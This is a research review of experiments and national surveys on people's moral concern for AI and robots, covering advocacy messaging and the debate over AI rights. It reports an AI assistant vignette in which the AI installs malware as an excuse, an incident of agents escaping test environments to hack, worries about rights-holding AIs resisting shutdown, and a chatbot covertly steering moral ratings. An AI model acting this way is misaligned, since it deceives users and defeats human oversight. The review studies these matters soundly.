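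*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported more favorable results among 110 people who already had AI companions. By their third week with an unfamiliar, generic chatbot, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. The participants were inclined to bond with chatbots, and the study again measured how they perceived the bot.

Some behavior in these studies looks like consideration for the AI. At the end of the four-week trial, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, but warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones on average, and some people say goodbye out of habit. In each of three rounds of the game in *Moral Concern for AI*, participants could harm GPT-4o for a small bonus or spare it. It vividly simulated suffering when harmed and expressed gratitude when spared. Participants harmed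 it in 1.4 rounds on average and became less willing to do so in later rounds. Contact with the AI may have made them gentler, but they may also have wanted to avoid another unpleasant display. Giving some players an ordinary conversation with the chatbot before the first round would help separate these explanations.

### How one AI's misconduct affects the rest

Contact with one AI can raise concern for AIs in general only if people generalize from that AI to others. Psychologists call this moral spillover, the transfer of moral attitudes from one being or setting to another. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested it in two preregistered experiments with 720 and 684 Americans. Participants read about an office assistant, either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, disrupting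 everyone's work and getting colleagues scolded. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software by the usual procedure.

The first experiment asked about chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group. The second named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. The moral concern scale included the question about respect from the Corion experiments. The effects below are converted from the published averages and standard errors.

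| Moral concern (1–7) | After misconduct | After neutral conduct | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (Experiment 1) | 3.45 | 3.82 | −0.25 |
| Human assistants (Experiment 1) | 5.53 | 5.89 | −0.41 |
| Ezal, an AI (Experiment 2) | 3.64 | 4.89 | −0.84 |
| AIs in general (Experiment 2) | 3.65 | 4.28 | −0.45 |
| Ezal, a human (Experiment 2) | 4.76 | 6.45 | −1.76 |
| Humans in general (Experiment 2) | 6.34 | 6.59 | −0.39 |

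One AI's misconduct lowered concern for AIs in general by 0.63 points, half as much as it lowered concern for that AI. When a human misbehaved, concern for humans in general fell about 15 percent as much as concern for that person. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They suggest that people see AIs as all alike, as they often see groups they don't belong to, but know from experience how much humans vary.

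The evidence for a double standard in moral concern is less clear than Manoli and colleagues suggest. They report no significant drop in concern for humans in general (*p* = .47), but the published averages differ by 3.5 standard errors, which would normally be highly significant. Nearly everyone rates humans close to the top of the scale, so scores vary little and a quarter of a point is a sizable shift. Measured in standard deviations, concern for humans fell almost as much as concern for AIs. The double standard is much clearer in judgments of how likely each group is to behave badly, which rose by 1.10 points for AIs and only 0.10 for humans.

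Neither experiment included an assistant that behaved well, so they can't show whether good conduct raises concern for AIs in general. Manoli and colleagues list this as a question for future research. In studies of human groups, a friendly encounter with one member often improves opinions of the whole group. But people already expect AI assistants to be helpful, so one more helpful assistant may change little. The participants also only read about Ezal, whereas someone who has used a chatbot happily for months may blame only that product when it misbehaves, or may feel let down by all chatbots.

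## How large the effects are and how long they last

The table below lists the main experiments in order, from the largest increase in moral concern to the largest decrease. Experiments without a numerical estimate for moral concern come last. Many figures are approximate because they are converted from published averages or test statistics. Each of the two Corion rows combines three experiments and gives the effect on the respect scale.

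| Source | Intervention, and what the comparison group received | People | Outcome closest to moral concern | *d* for that outcome (95% interval) | Effect on perceived mind (*d* unless noted) | Behavior measured | Time of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanibe and colleagues | Imagining repairing a robot; imagining moving it | 54 | Moral rights of that robot | 0.57 (0.03 to 1.1) | 0.8 (pleasure) | No | Same session |
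| Küster and colleagues | Video of a robot being mistreated; video of it unharmed | 128 | Compassion and protection for that robot | 0.33 (−0.02 to 0.68) | No significant change | No | Same session |
| Pauketat and colleagues | AI described as able to feel; as unable to feel | 2,448 | Respect for AIs in general | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.39) | 2.1 | No | Same session |
| Lima and colleagues (legal facts) | Examples of non-human legal persons; human examples | 688 | Support for 11 rights | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.45) | Not measured | No | Same session |
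| Schömbs and colleagues | Personal story about a robot; technical text | 180 | Empathy for that robot | 0.27 (−0.02 to 0.56) | No significant change | Petition | Same session |
| Pauketat and colleagues | AI described as autonomous; as not autonomous | 2,446 | Respect for AIs in general | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34) | 0.8 | No | Same session |
| Ladak and colleagues | Imagining an emulation's feelings; no instructions | 184 | Concern for emulations | −0.05 (−0.34 to 0.24) | Not measured | No | Same session |
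| Manoli and colleagues | Story of an AI's misconduct; story of neutral conduct | 340 | Concern for AIs in general | −0.45 (−0.66 to −0.24) | No comparable figure | No | Same session |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Robots that die in mines; no further information | 346 | Concern for those robots | −0.57 (−0.79 to −0.35) | 7 points lower out of 100 (understanding of harm) | No | Same session |
| Lima and colleagues (AI art) | Pricing an AI's pictures; rating the AI before seeing them | 263 | Moral consideration for that AI | No significant difference | Mostly unchanged | No | Same session |
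| De Freitas and colleagues | Video arguing that robots could have minds; video arguing the opposite | 200 | None | Not measured | 1.26 | Donation | Same session |
| Wieringa and colleagues | Story of a robot being stabbed; of it being re-oiled | 1,106 | None | Not measured | 0.24 and 0.29 (pain), about 0 (mind overall) | No | Same session |
| Darling and colleagues | Story about a toy robot; no story | 101 | None | Not measured | Not measured | Hesitation (*d* ≈ 0.4) | Same session |
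| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks with a warm chatbot; with a cold one | 2,028 | None | Not measured | 4.9 points higher out of 100 (belief that AI is conscious) | Saying goodbye | Last session |

The three increases with reasonably narrow intervals lie between 0.26 and 0.31, which is small by the usual convention. One of them is an increase in support for rights, which people can favor without caring about the robot. The two clear decreases are larger, but this doesn't show that concern is easier to lower than to raise. The fairest comparison is between the two effects on concern for AIs in general, 0.31 for being told that an AI can feel and −0.45 for reading about an AI's misconduct. Their sizes differ by 0.14 with a standard error of about 0.12, so the gap could be due to chance.

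### Beliefs about minds move more than moral concern

When Corion was described as able to feel, people's perceptions of its mind changed about seven times as much as their respect for AIs. The gap remains when the effects are measured as a share of the scale's length instead of in standard deviations. In the experiment that varied only sentience, the description moved ratings of Corion's capacity to feel by 63 percent of the scale's length, and the respect and fairness scores by 6 or 7 percent.

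The gap arises partly because participants rated the mind of one assistant but their moral concern for AIs in general. The misconduct experiment measured concern for both, so it can be used to estimate roughly how much this matters. Concern fell by 0.84 for the assistant that misbehaved and by 0.45 for AIs in general. Describing Corion as sentient raised concern for AIs in general by 0.31. If the same ratio applies, concern for Corion rose by about 0.31 × 0.84 / 0.45 ≈ 0.58, which is still less than a third of the effect on its perceived mind.

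Moral concern also doesn't rise at a fixed rate as people perceive more mind. The sentience description raised respect by about 0.15 for each standard deviation it added to perceived mind. At that rate, the autonomy description should have raised respect by about 0.12, but the increase was 0.26. People who watched someone shove the robot Atlas showed more concern for it but didn't see more of a mind in it. An advocate therefore can't substitute a measure of perceived mind for a measure of moral concern, even after correcting for the larger effects on perceived mind.

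### Why the true effects may differ

Small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With 27 people in each group, an estimate has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant. If the true effect of imagining repairing a robot were to raise concern by 0.3, the experiment would have less than a one in five chance of producing a significant result. Significant estimates would average about 0.7, more than twice the true effect. The published estimate of 0.57 is just above the threshold, as one would expect if the true effect were much smaller.

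Selective publication makes this worse, because journals and researchers prefer significant results. It is reassuring that several of the teams preregistered their experiments and that some published results that contradicted their predictions, but preregistration does not oblige anyone to publish. The table contains too few comparable experiments for the usual statistical tests of publication bias, and nobody knows how many small robot studies with null results went unpublished.

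The Corion estimates are the least vulnerable to both problems because they come from three large, preregistered experiments, and sentience had a positive effect on respect in all of them. They are limited by who took part and what the participants read.

Most of the larger experiments recruited people through paid online survey panels. In the Corion experiments, about 70 percent of participants were white and the average participant was somewhat liberal. In the last of these experiments, nearly a quarter of participants worked with AI. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within such a group, but it can't show whether conservatives or people who avoid computers would react the same way.

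Panel members also read what they are given, and researchers usually exclude those who fail an attention check. Outside an experiment, most people skim a message or never see it. If one person in five read a description as carefully as these participants did, and the rest ignored it, an effect of 0.31 would shrink to about 0.06 across the whole audience.

Corion and the emulated factory worker are fictional. Pauketat and colleagues call their method "science fiction science", and it lets researchers specify exactly what a machine is like. But people who hear the same description of a real company's AI may suspect a sales pitch. Participants also give up nothing by respecting an imaginary assistant, while protecting a real one might make it slower or more expensive. Both differences suggest that real campaigns would have smaller effects than the experiments. However, a real machine can hold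 someone's attention for months, much longer than a few paragraphs about Corion can.

### Experiments with a follow-up

None of the experiments in the table measured moral concern again after a delay, and no other published experiment on robots or AI seems to have done so. Nobody knows whether the effect of describing an AI as sentient lasts until the next day.

The closest evidence concerns outcomes other than moral concern. The students who watched *Robot and Frank* still had a clearer idea of service robots about 16 days later, but this doesn't establish whether sympathy also lasts.

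Kirk and colleagues found no significant effect on belief in AI consciousness about a month after a single conversation with a warm chatbot. Judging from the reported *p*-value, the 95 percent interval runs from about −1.2 to 2.9 points out of 100, so a lasting effect as large as the 4.9 points seen after four weeks of conversations is unlikely. But Kirk and colleagues did not measure this belief straight after the single conversation, which may never have had an effect. They also did not follow up with people in the four-week trial after the conversations ended, so it is unknown how long the 4.9-point effect lasts.

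Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, 133 people completed another survey. It left out the questions about how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so it doesn't show whether those impressions lasted.

Their trial also illustrates the risk of measuring only once. On days 7 and 14, chatbot users wanted company and support more than word-game players did (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a five-point scale on day 7). By day 21 there was no significant difference, although both groups were still doing their daily task.

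Conversations with a chatbot may change moral judgments for longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, then talked aloud with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the acts again. The changes were still present at a follow-up about two weeks later. But these judgments were about human wrongdoing, on which people have firm views and much experience, so the result is only indirect evidence about moral concern for AI.

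### Conversations whose effects lasted three months

The best evidence that a short intervention can durably change attitudes toward a group comes from research on prejudice. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested doorstep conversations with Miami voters about transgender people, shortly after the county passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The experiment was an important new test because an influential earlier paper by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, on similar conversations about gay marriage, had been retracted (Stanford Graduate School of Business, interview with Broockman).

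Canvassers spoke to 501 people who had earlier answered what looked like an unrelated opinion survey. A random half of the households on the list were assigned a conversation about transgender people, and the rest were assigned one about recycling. The first kind took about ten minutes and went roughly as follows:

1. The canvasser told the voter that they might have to vote on whether to repeal the law, and asked for their views.
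2. The voter watched a video with arguments on both sides.
3. The canvasser asked about a time when other people had judged the voter negatively for being different.
4. The canvasser encouraged the voter to use that memory to understand what transgender people experience.
5. The voter described whether the conversation had changed their mind, and how.

Online surveys followed after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months. In every survey, people who had talked about transgender people were more accepting of them, and their feelings toward them were about 10 points warmer on a 100-point "feeling thermometer". For comparison, average feelings toward gay men and lesbians in the United States warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The reported test statistic implies an effect on overall acceptance of no more than about 0.4 standard deviations. This is about the same size as the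 effects in the better robot experiments, but it was still present after three months.

For the first three weeks, the two groups did not differ in their support for the law. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question, and a difference of 0.36 points on a seven-point scale appeared. The difference was 0.40 points immediately after everyone watched a television advertisement attacking such laws, and 0.30 points at three months, when the advertisement's effect had faded. The last two differences were significant only in one-tailed tests. Surveys about AI could also miss a change in attitudes if people don't understand terms such as "sentient AI" or "artificial entities".

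Reading about Corion, or looking at cards on legal history for a minute or two, takes much less effort than talking with a canvasser. Nobody asked these participants to defend an opinion or connect what they read to their own lives. The voters did most of the talking in the doorstep conversations, and Broockman told Scientific American that the canvasser's skill lies in getting the voter to do "mental work". Many laboratory studies have found that people hold on to attitudes longer when they have thought them through. The voters had also heard the opposing arguments and had a real law to decide on.

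Time spent talking is probably not the main cause of a large or lasting effect. People in the four-week chatbot trial spent well over an hour talking to an AI, yet the warm versions changed beliefs about AI consciousness only slightly. The chatbots weren't trying to change those beliefs, however. Broockman and Kalla acknowledge that they can't say which part of the conversation made its effect last, because they tested it as a whole.

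It is uncertain whether the method would work for AI. Voters already knew that transgender people have feelings, and most could remember being judged unfairly themselves. Someone who thinks a chatbot feels nothing may see no parallel between its situation and their own memory of being judged. The instruction to imagine an emulation's feelings had no detectable effect on moral concern, but it was only a few sentences on a screen and didn't ask readers to recall an experience of their own. No one seems to have tested this kind of doorstep conversation about AI.

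### A week after an animal farming video

Animal advocates' problem is closer to that of AI advocates, because both seek concern for beings that many people consider less important than humans. Faunalytics' *Reducing Prejudice Can Lead To Dietary Changes* describes two online experiments. In the first, 603 people either received no intervention or watched a video of real practices in farming and other industries. Some of the viewers were also asked to take the animals' perspective, and some of those then took a bias test rigged to label them as biased towards harming animals.

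In the first experiment, no version of the program significantly changed speciesist attitudes. The two versions that included perspective taking had a small to medium effect on people's intentions to eat fewer animal products or avoid zoos. The second experiment, with 600 people, compared the full program with no intervention and asked about diet a week later. Participants in the program cut their consumption of animal products by about 16 percent more than the comparison group did, or almost one day's worth a week. The program also had a small effect on speciesist attitudes in this experiment.

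The dietary result is encouraging but comes from self-reports. Participants had watched footage of farms and been told that they were biased, so a week later they could easily have guessed which answers the researchers wanted. This may not fully explain the result, because a general wish to please would probably have lowered reported consumption of meat, dairy and eggs alike. Participants reported eating less meat and dairy but not fewer eggs, and the video had shown less of the egg industry. Faunalytics cautions that one week is too short to show whether the change would last.

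The program had several advantages over the robot vignettes. It showed real animals, and at each meal its viewers had a reminder of what they had seen and a chance to act on it. People who read about Corion had no comparable opportunity, since there is no agreement on what treating a chatbot better would mean. If acting on concern helps to sustain it, the effects of AI vignettes may fade faster than those of the farming video, but no experiment has compared them.

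### Five years of national surveys

Another way to judge the size of a laboratory effect is to compare it with changes in public opinion. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organization, has asked national samples of American adults the same questions since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that the share who agreed that sentient AIs should be treated with respect fell from 75 percent in 2021 to 64 percent in 2026.

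A drop in a percentage can be converted into standard deviations if one assumes that opinions follow a bell curve and that the point at which people start to agree has stayed the same:

1. If 75 percent agree, that point lies 0.674 standard deviations below the average opinion.
2. If 64 percent agree, it lies 0.358 standard deviations below the average.
3. Average opinion has therefore fallen by 0.674 − 0.358 ≈ 0.32 standard deviations.

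The 95 percent interval for the fall since 2021 runs from about 0.21 to 0.42, based on 1,232 people in the first survey and 1,344 in the latest. This interval doesn't account for survey weighting. The fall is about as large as the 0.31 rise in respect produced by describing Corion as able to feel. To restore the 2021 average, a message that effective would have to reach every American adult and have a lasting effect.

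The same conversion works for other questions. The 2026 figures on legal rights and harm come from Gault (2026), *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*.

| Share who agree | 2021 | 2026 | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs should be treated with respect | 75% | 64% | −0.32 |
| Support for welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% | −0.20 |
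| Support for legal rights for sentient AIs | 37% | 31% | −0.17 |
| AI may be harmful to people | 69% | 82% | +0.42 |
| Some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% | −0.04 |

Concern declined unevenly. Anthis and colleagues found that mind perception and moral concern had both increased significantly by 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Support for legal rights was 38 percent that year, so most of the decline on that question came later.

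A drop in belief that AIs have minds can't easily explain the decline. The share of people who think some AIs are already sentient barely changed. More people saw emotions and feelings in AI in 2023 than in 2021. By 2026 that share was back at its 2021 level, but agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect was 11 points lower than in 2021. The moral questions are also about AIs that are sentient by definition, so people have become less willing to respect an AI even on the assumption that it can feel.

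Greater fear of AI is a plausible cause. Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, suggests that people are reacting against including sentient AIs in their moral circle as if such AIs already existed. Jacy Reese Anthis, the institute's co-founder, mentioned low-quality AI content, data centers and job losses to Gault. The misconduct experiment gives some support to this kind of explanation, because one story about an AI's bad behavior lowered moral concern for AIs in general. But describing Corion as autonomous made AI seem more harmful and also increased moral concern, so fear does not always reduce it.

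A trend can't show what caused the change, because the whole country went through the same five years, and there is no comparison population that saw chatbots spread without layoffs, or data centers built without chatbots. The phrase "sentient AI" may also bring different things to mind than it did in 2021, when many people would have thought of a film robot instead of a product on their phone. Each survey questioned different people, so the trend also can't show whose minds changed.

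The trend doesn't establish that contact with AI caused it, although Gault's article carries the summary "The more people interact with AI, the more they dislike it". In the rating study of 26 entities, people more familiar with AI rated AI systems higher in moral patiency, and in the four-week trial people came to like the cold chatbots better over time. Researchers could survey the same people each year to see whether concern fell most among those who used AI more or those who grew more afraid of it. To test whether news about AI lowers concern, they could randomly assign people to read a month of stories about either job losses or another subject, then question them again some weeks after the reading ended.

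## What the results mean for people who design advocacy

People who campaign about AI welfare have to choose a message before anyone knows how long its effect will last. The experiments can inform that choice, but some options have much better evidence than others. In the table below, "moderate" means that several large randomized experiments measured moral concern directly. "Weak" means that only one did, or that the experiments were small or measured something else, such as hesitation or empathy. No option is rated "strong", because no experiment seems to have measured moral concern again later, and most of the machines were fictional.

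| Choice | Advice | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that an AI can feel | Say it only of systems for which it may be true | Moderate | Three experiments by one team about one fictional assistant |
| Mentioning that an AI acts on its own | Leave it out unless the argument needs it | Moderate | Three experiments from the same series |
| Telling one robot's story | Use it to hold attention, and expect a small effect at most | Weak | Several small experiments, mostly on other outcomes |
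| Asking people to imagine an AI's feelings | Leave it out | Weak | A single experiment |
| Showing someone mistreating a robot | Test it first | Weak | A single experiment, with an effect for one robot out of two |
| Describing a class of robots that people use up | Avoid it until someone repeats the study | Weak | A single experiment, though with a large effect |
| Citing corporations and rivers as legal persons | Use it to argue for legal rights, not for kindness | Weak | A single experiment and a small repeat |
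| Picking a receptive audience | Nothing firm to recommend | Weak | Comparisons between subgroups |

### Feelings, autonomy and stories

The best-supported message is also the hardest to use honestly, because Corion has feelings in the story and few experts think any current chatbot does. Nobody knows how much a truthful message about future systems would increase people's concern.

Messages about real systems can at least change beliefs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which short videos presenting language models as companions affected which mental capacities people attributed to the models. The same technique could easily spread false beliefs. Pauketat and colleagues warn designers not to mislead users about what a system can do, partly because users who think a chatbot has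 feelings may form attachments that endanger them.

Autonomy is a poor addition to a message about an AI's feelings. In the larger Corion experiments, describing the AI as autonomous added little to the concern that sentience had already produced, and it made AI seem more harmful. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that stories about an AI's sensations and moods may be less threatening than stories that also give it autonomy or humanlike wisdom. But people who learned only that Corion could feel assumed that it was fairly autonomous too. It may therefore be better to state the limits of an AI's autonomy, for instance that it acts only when someone asks it to, although that would be untrue of a growing number of AI agents.

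The main reason to tell one robot's story is that a character may keep people reading. The experiments can't show how many people would have stopped after the first line, because participants were paid to read. If a campaign uses a story, the Hexbug experiment suggests that a plain history may work as well as a name and a favorite color. The campaign can also leave out the request to imagine the character's feelings, since that request did not detectably raise concern for the emulated factory worker.

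Format may matter as much as content. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. Those conversations were about political issues, however, and a chatbot arguing for concern about chatbots would raise suspicions that one arguing about taxes does not. A campaign that used a chatbot this way would have to disclose it.

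### Exploitation and legal precedent

Only the radioactive mines experiment supports the advice against describing exploited robots. The proposed explanation is that people deny a victim's mind to excuse their own benefit. If that is right, the problem would be worse outside the laboratory, because many readers of a campaign about chatbots use one every day, whereas participants gained nothing from the imaginary mines. A campaigner could try to make caring easier by pairing the description with a remedy that demands little of readers, such as letting a chatbot end an abusive conversation. This follows from the theory, but nobody seems to have tested it with AI.

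The evidence leans slightly toward showing a single act of cruelty. But viewers of the Atlas video answered questions only about Atlas, and campaigners need people to care about machines they haven't seen. If the attack is staged, critics can also say that the campaigners hurt the robot themselves.

Citing legal precedent suits a campaign for a specific legal right, but it had no detectable effect on support for protection from cruelty, the right closest to moral concern. It also gives opponents an argument. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, trace the legal fiction of the corporate person to a papal commentary of 1250, which gave monasteries some rights while stressing that they had no souls. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they warn that companies run entirely by AI would be part of a slippery slope toward a "rights monster" that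 disempowers humans. Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run by itself, which would in practice give the agent the rights that companies have. Campaigners who cite corporations as a reassuring precedent may therefore remind some readers of the danger they fear from AI rights.

### Choosing an audience

Subgroup results are of little use for choosing whom to address. Compassionate people seemed to respond more to a robot's story, and people friendly to robots seemed to respond more to legal facts, but both studies measured these traits after the intervention. The people who respond most may also have needed the least persuading.

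Averages can hide large disagreements. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, many participants gave the most advanced imaginary systems very low ratings for consciousness, while others gave very high ones. A message that pushed these groups further apart could leave the average unchanged. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* warns that the subject may become politically divisive, with people relying on group loyalty where evidence is missing. No experiment has varied whether the messenger shares the audience's political affiliation.

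Advocates can also target groups other than the general public. The Sentience Institute says it focuses mainly on changing institutions, and a few engineers or legislators may have more influence over how companies treat AI than thousands of survey participants. None of the main experiments recruited engineers or legislators, so applying the results to them is guesswork.

### The dispute over whether to raise concern

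All this advice assumes that raising concern is a good idea. Scholars disagreed about that well before ChatGPT. Harris and Anthis found authors who favored moral consideration for artificial entities because it would improve human character, and others who opposed it because it would damage human society.

The Sentience Institute's staff ran several of the experiments on moral concern, including those with Corion, so its goals are relevant here. Its *Our Perspective*, last updated in 2023, describes a society that gives full moral consideration to every being with good or bad experiences, but doesn't treat them all alike, since their interests differ. The institute argues that digital minds could be easy to copy and so might exist in enormous numbers. Many would be unlike humans, and people could neglect them without malice, as they neglect many animals. The institute also favors legal rights,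 which it regards as one of the main ways societies came to protect more humans.

In July 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and Lucius Caviola wrote a Guardian article for a general audience titled "Could AI Be Conscious?" According to PRISM's summary of its interview with Caviola, he worries that people might create vast populations of digital beings that can suffer, or fail to recognize consciousness where it exists. He wants social science and forecasting to help people avoid both mistakes.

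Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, lists that article among the writings he opposes. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026), he argues that AIs are not conscious and that consciousness probably depends on being alive, because it evolved to help organisms sustain themselves. He especially objects to Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. He argues that a model trained on that document will express the same uncertainty, so its words are not evidence of an inner life. He worries most that humans may be unable to restrain a system more capable than they are if it also believes it has rights.

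Suleyman illustrates the danger with an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents broke out of their test environments and coordinated a hacking attack. He asks readers to imagine that the same agents believed humans had imprisoned them unfairly. The incident shows what such agents can do, but he doesn't claim they held this belief, so it isn't evidence of how the belief would change their behavior.

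Hoel and Aguirre leave more room for doubt about consciousness. They think the architecture of current systems makes it unlikely but don't rule it out for machines in general. Their argument has two parts:

1. Natural personhood, the kind that humans have, requires a unified conscious subject that endures over time. Even if today's systems were conscious, they would not qualify, and the fact that many now work as swarms makes the fit worse.
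2. Corporate-style personhood would not stay limited. AIs are easier to humanize than companies and can plead their own case, so almost any right would help them to gain more.

In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel adds that freedom from control is "what rights are for", and that AIs with a vote could outnumber human voters by copying themselves. He and Aguirre recommend that humans keep control of AI systems and that developers adopt "qualiaphobic" networks, designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Hoel says such designs would keep it morally consistent to deny AIs personhood, which suggests that a conscious machine would trouble him too.

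Others object on grounds of accountability. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes companies that claim constitutional protection for their chatbots' words when sued over harm those words caused. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that legal rights might stop humans from shutting down dangerous systems (reported in Digital Minds Newsletter, *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*).

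Supporters and opponents of moral consideration for AIs both appeal to safety. The Sentience Institute suggests that aligning AI with human interests may be very difficult if humans exclude AIs from moral consideration, and even harder if humans and AIs are in open conflict. Suleyman thinks including them would make AI harder to control. Experiments on human attitudes can't settle who is right, because that depends on how AI systems would behave.

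The results bear on the opponents' argument that concern for AIs leads to rights for them. Among Americans, support for treating sentient AIs with respect is about twice as common as support for giving them legal rights, so people evidently can hold the first view without the second. This weakens the claim that a campaign for kindness must end in personhood, but only partly, because Hoel and Aguirre expect much of the pressure for personhood to come from companies and the AIs themselves.

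### Better-informed concern

A third position is that messages should aim at accurate beliefs and let concern rise or fall accordingly. *Digital Minds* points out that honest factual errors could lead to terrible outcomes, even among people who support protecting sentient AI. They might ignore a being that suffers, or sacrifice human interests for a program that feels nothing.

In nearly all the experiments, a misleading message would count as a success if it raised concern. To tell whether a message made people's concern better informed or just greater, researchers would have to compare people's beliefs with a benchmark. One benchmark comes from the survey of 67 experts that Caviola ran with Brad Saad, in which the typical estimate was a 50 percent chance that conscious AI will exist by 2050.

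Suppose experts put this chance at 50 percent, while one person puts it at 10 percent and another at 90. Each person is off by 40 points. A stirring message adds 10 points to both answers. This raises the average belief but leaves the average error at 40, because one person is now off by 30 points and the other by 50. A more informative message moves each person 10 points toward the expert estimate, which cuts the average error to 30 but leaves the average belief unchanged. A trial that measured only average belief would make the first message look successful and show no effect of the second.

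Expert opinion is a debatable benchmark, and Suleyman would reject it. Researchers could also compare answers with those of a second group, such as the AI researchers surveyed in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), and report both comparisons. They could add factual questions whose answers both camps accept, such as whether a company can train a chatbot to claim feelings.

Another test is whether a message helps people distinguish between systems. Participants could rate several, including a pocket calculator and a chatbot scripted to say it is in pain. Better-informed people should not become more worried about the calculator, and the chatbot's script alone should not change their concern much. If a message raises concern for every system, it has probably made people more generous with their ratings rather than better informed.

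The questions also need careful wording. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* notes that people who call a chatbot conscious may be speaking figuratively, or may hold an attitude somewhere between make-believe and belief. It helps to ask people how likely they think it is that a system is conscious, and to ask separately how much its treatment would matter if it could suffer. Two people with the same accurate beliefs about a system can still disagree on the second question, and no benchmark will show that either is wrong.

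### A trial that would inform a campaign

A useful trial would randomly assign people to three groups, each of which spends about five minutes reading material about a publicly available AI assistant. The first group reads the campaign's message, the second reads a rival message that makes Suleyman's case, and the third reads something neutral of the same length, perhaps on how data centers cool their chips. Comparing the first two groups with the neutral group, which the Corion experiments lacked, would show whether the campaign's message raised concern or the rival message lowered it.

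The main outcome would be moral concern for AI systems in general three months later. As in the Miami canvassing study, the follow-up should look like an unrelated opinion survey, so that participants have less reason to recall the message and guess which answer the researchers hope for. It would also include the accuracy questions and the perceived harm scale from the Corion experiments.

To measure behavior, a study could give each participant a two-dollar bonus at the follow-up and let them keep it or donate some of it to an organization that studies AI welfare or one that protects people from harmful AI. Unlike the donation in the robot minds experiment, this one would cost participants money. The study could instead use a game in which people can harm a chatbot for money. But PRISM reports that people refuse to harm an AI even when they say it isn't conscious, so a refusal reveals little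 about their beliefs.

The number of participants depends mainly on how much of the effect survives:

1. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect at the 5 percent threshold, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*² people.
2. An immediate effect of 0.25 requires 15.7 / 0.0625 ≈ 250 people per group.
3. If half the effect survives for three months, *d* falls to 0.125, and 15.7 / 0.0156 ≈ 1,000 people per group must finish.
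4. If 30 percent drop out, the team must recruit 1,000 / 0.7 ≈ 1,430 per group, or about 4,300 in all.

The assumption in the third step may be optimistic, and it strongly affects the sample size because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, only 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after one month. If 40 percent of an effect of 0.25 remained, each group would need about 1,570 people at the end of the study and 2,240 at the start.

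Surveying people before they see the message can reduce the number of participants needed. If their answers then correlate at 0.7 with their answers at the follow-up, adjusting for the earlier answers removes about half of the unexplained variation (0.7² = 0.49). Detecting an effect of 0.125 would then require only about 510 finishers, or 730 recruits, per group. The first survey should come some weeks before the message and hide the AI questions among others.

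The comparison must still be between groups, not between people's earlier and later answers. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, for example, the chatbot had hidden instructions to push low ratings up and high ratings down. Extreme answers tend to drift toward the middle when researchers repeat a question, so some of the movement in ratings would occur without any persuasion.

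If 1,000 people per group finish, the trial could detect a rise in the share who donate from 40 percent to about 46 percent. It would be too small to show which of two campaign messages of similar strength works better. If one beat the other by 0.10 at first and by 0.05 after three months, detecting the later difference would require nearly 6,300 people per group to finish. A campaign with several drafts would do better to compare them in a cheaper study that measures the effects on the same day, then test only the best in the long trial.

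Dropout can bias the results even when the same share of people leaves every group. Suppose that 30 percent leave each group, but those who leave the campaign group are people whom the message annoyed, and their concern is 0.3 standard deviations lower than that of the people who leave the neutral group. Even if the message had no average effect, the remaining members of the campaign group would then look more concerned by 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.13 standard deviations, which is as large as the effect the trial is designed to detect. Researchers could use the earlier survey to check whether different kinds of people had left each group, but not to identify who left because of the message. Persuading participants to return may therefore be a better use of money than recruiting extra ones.
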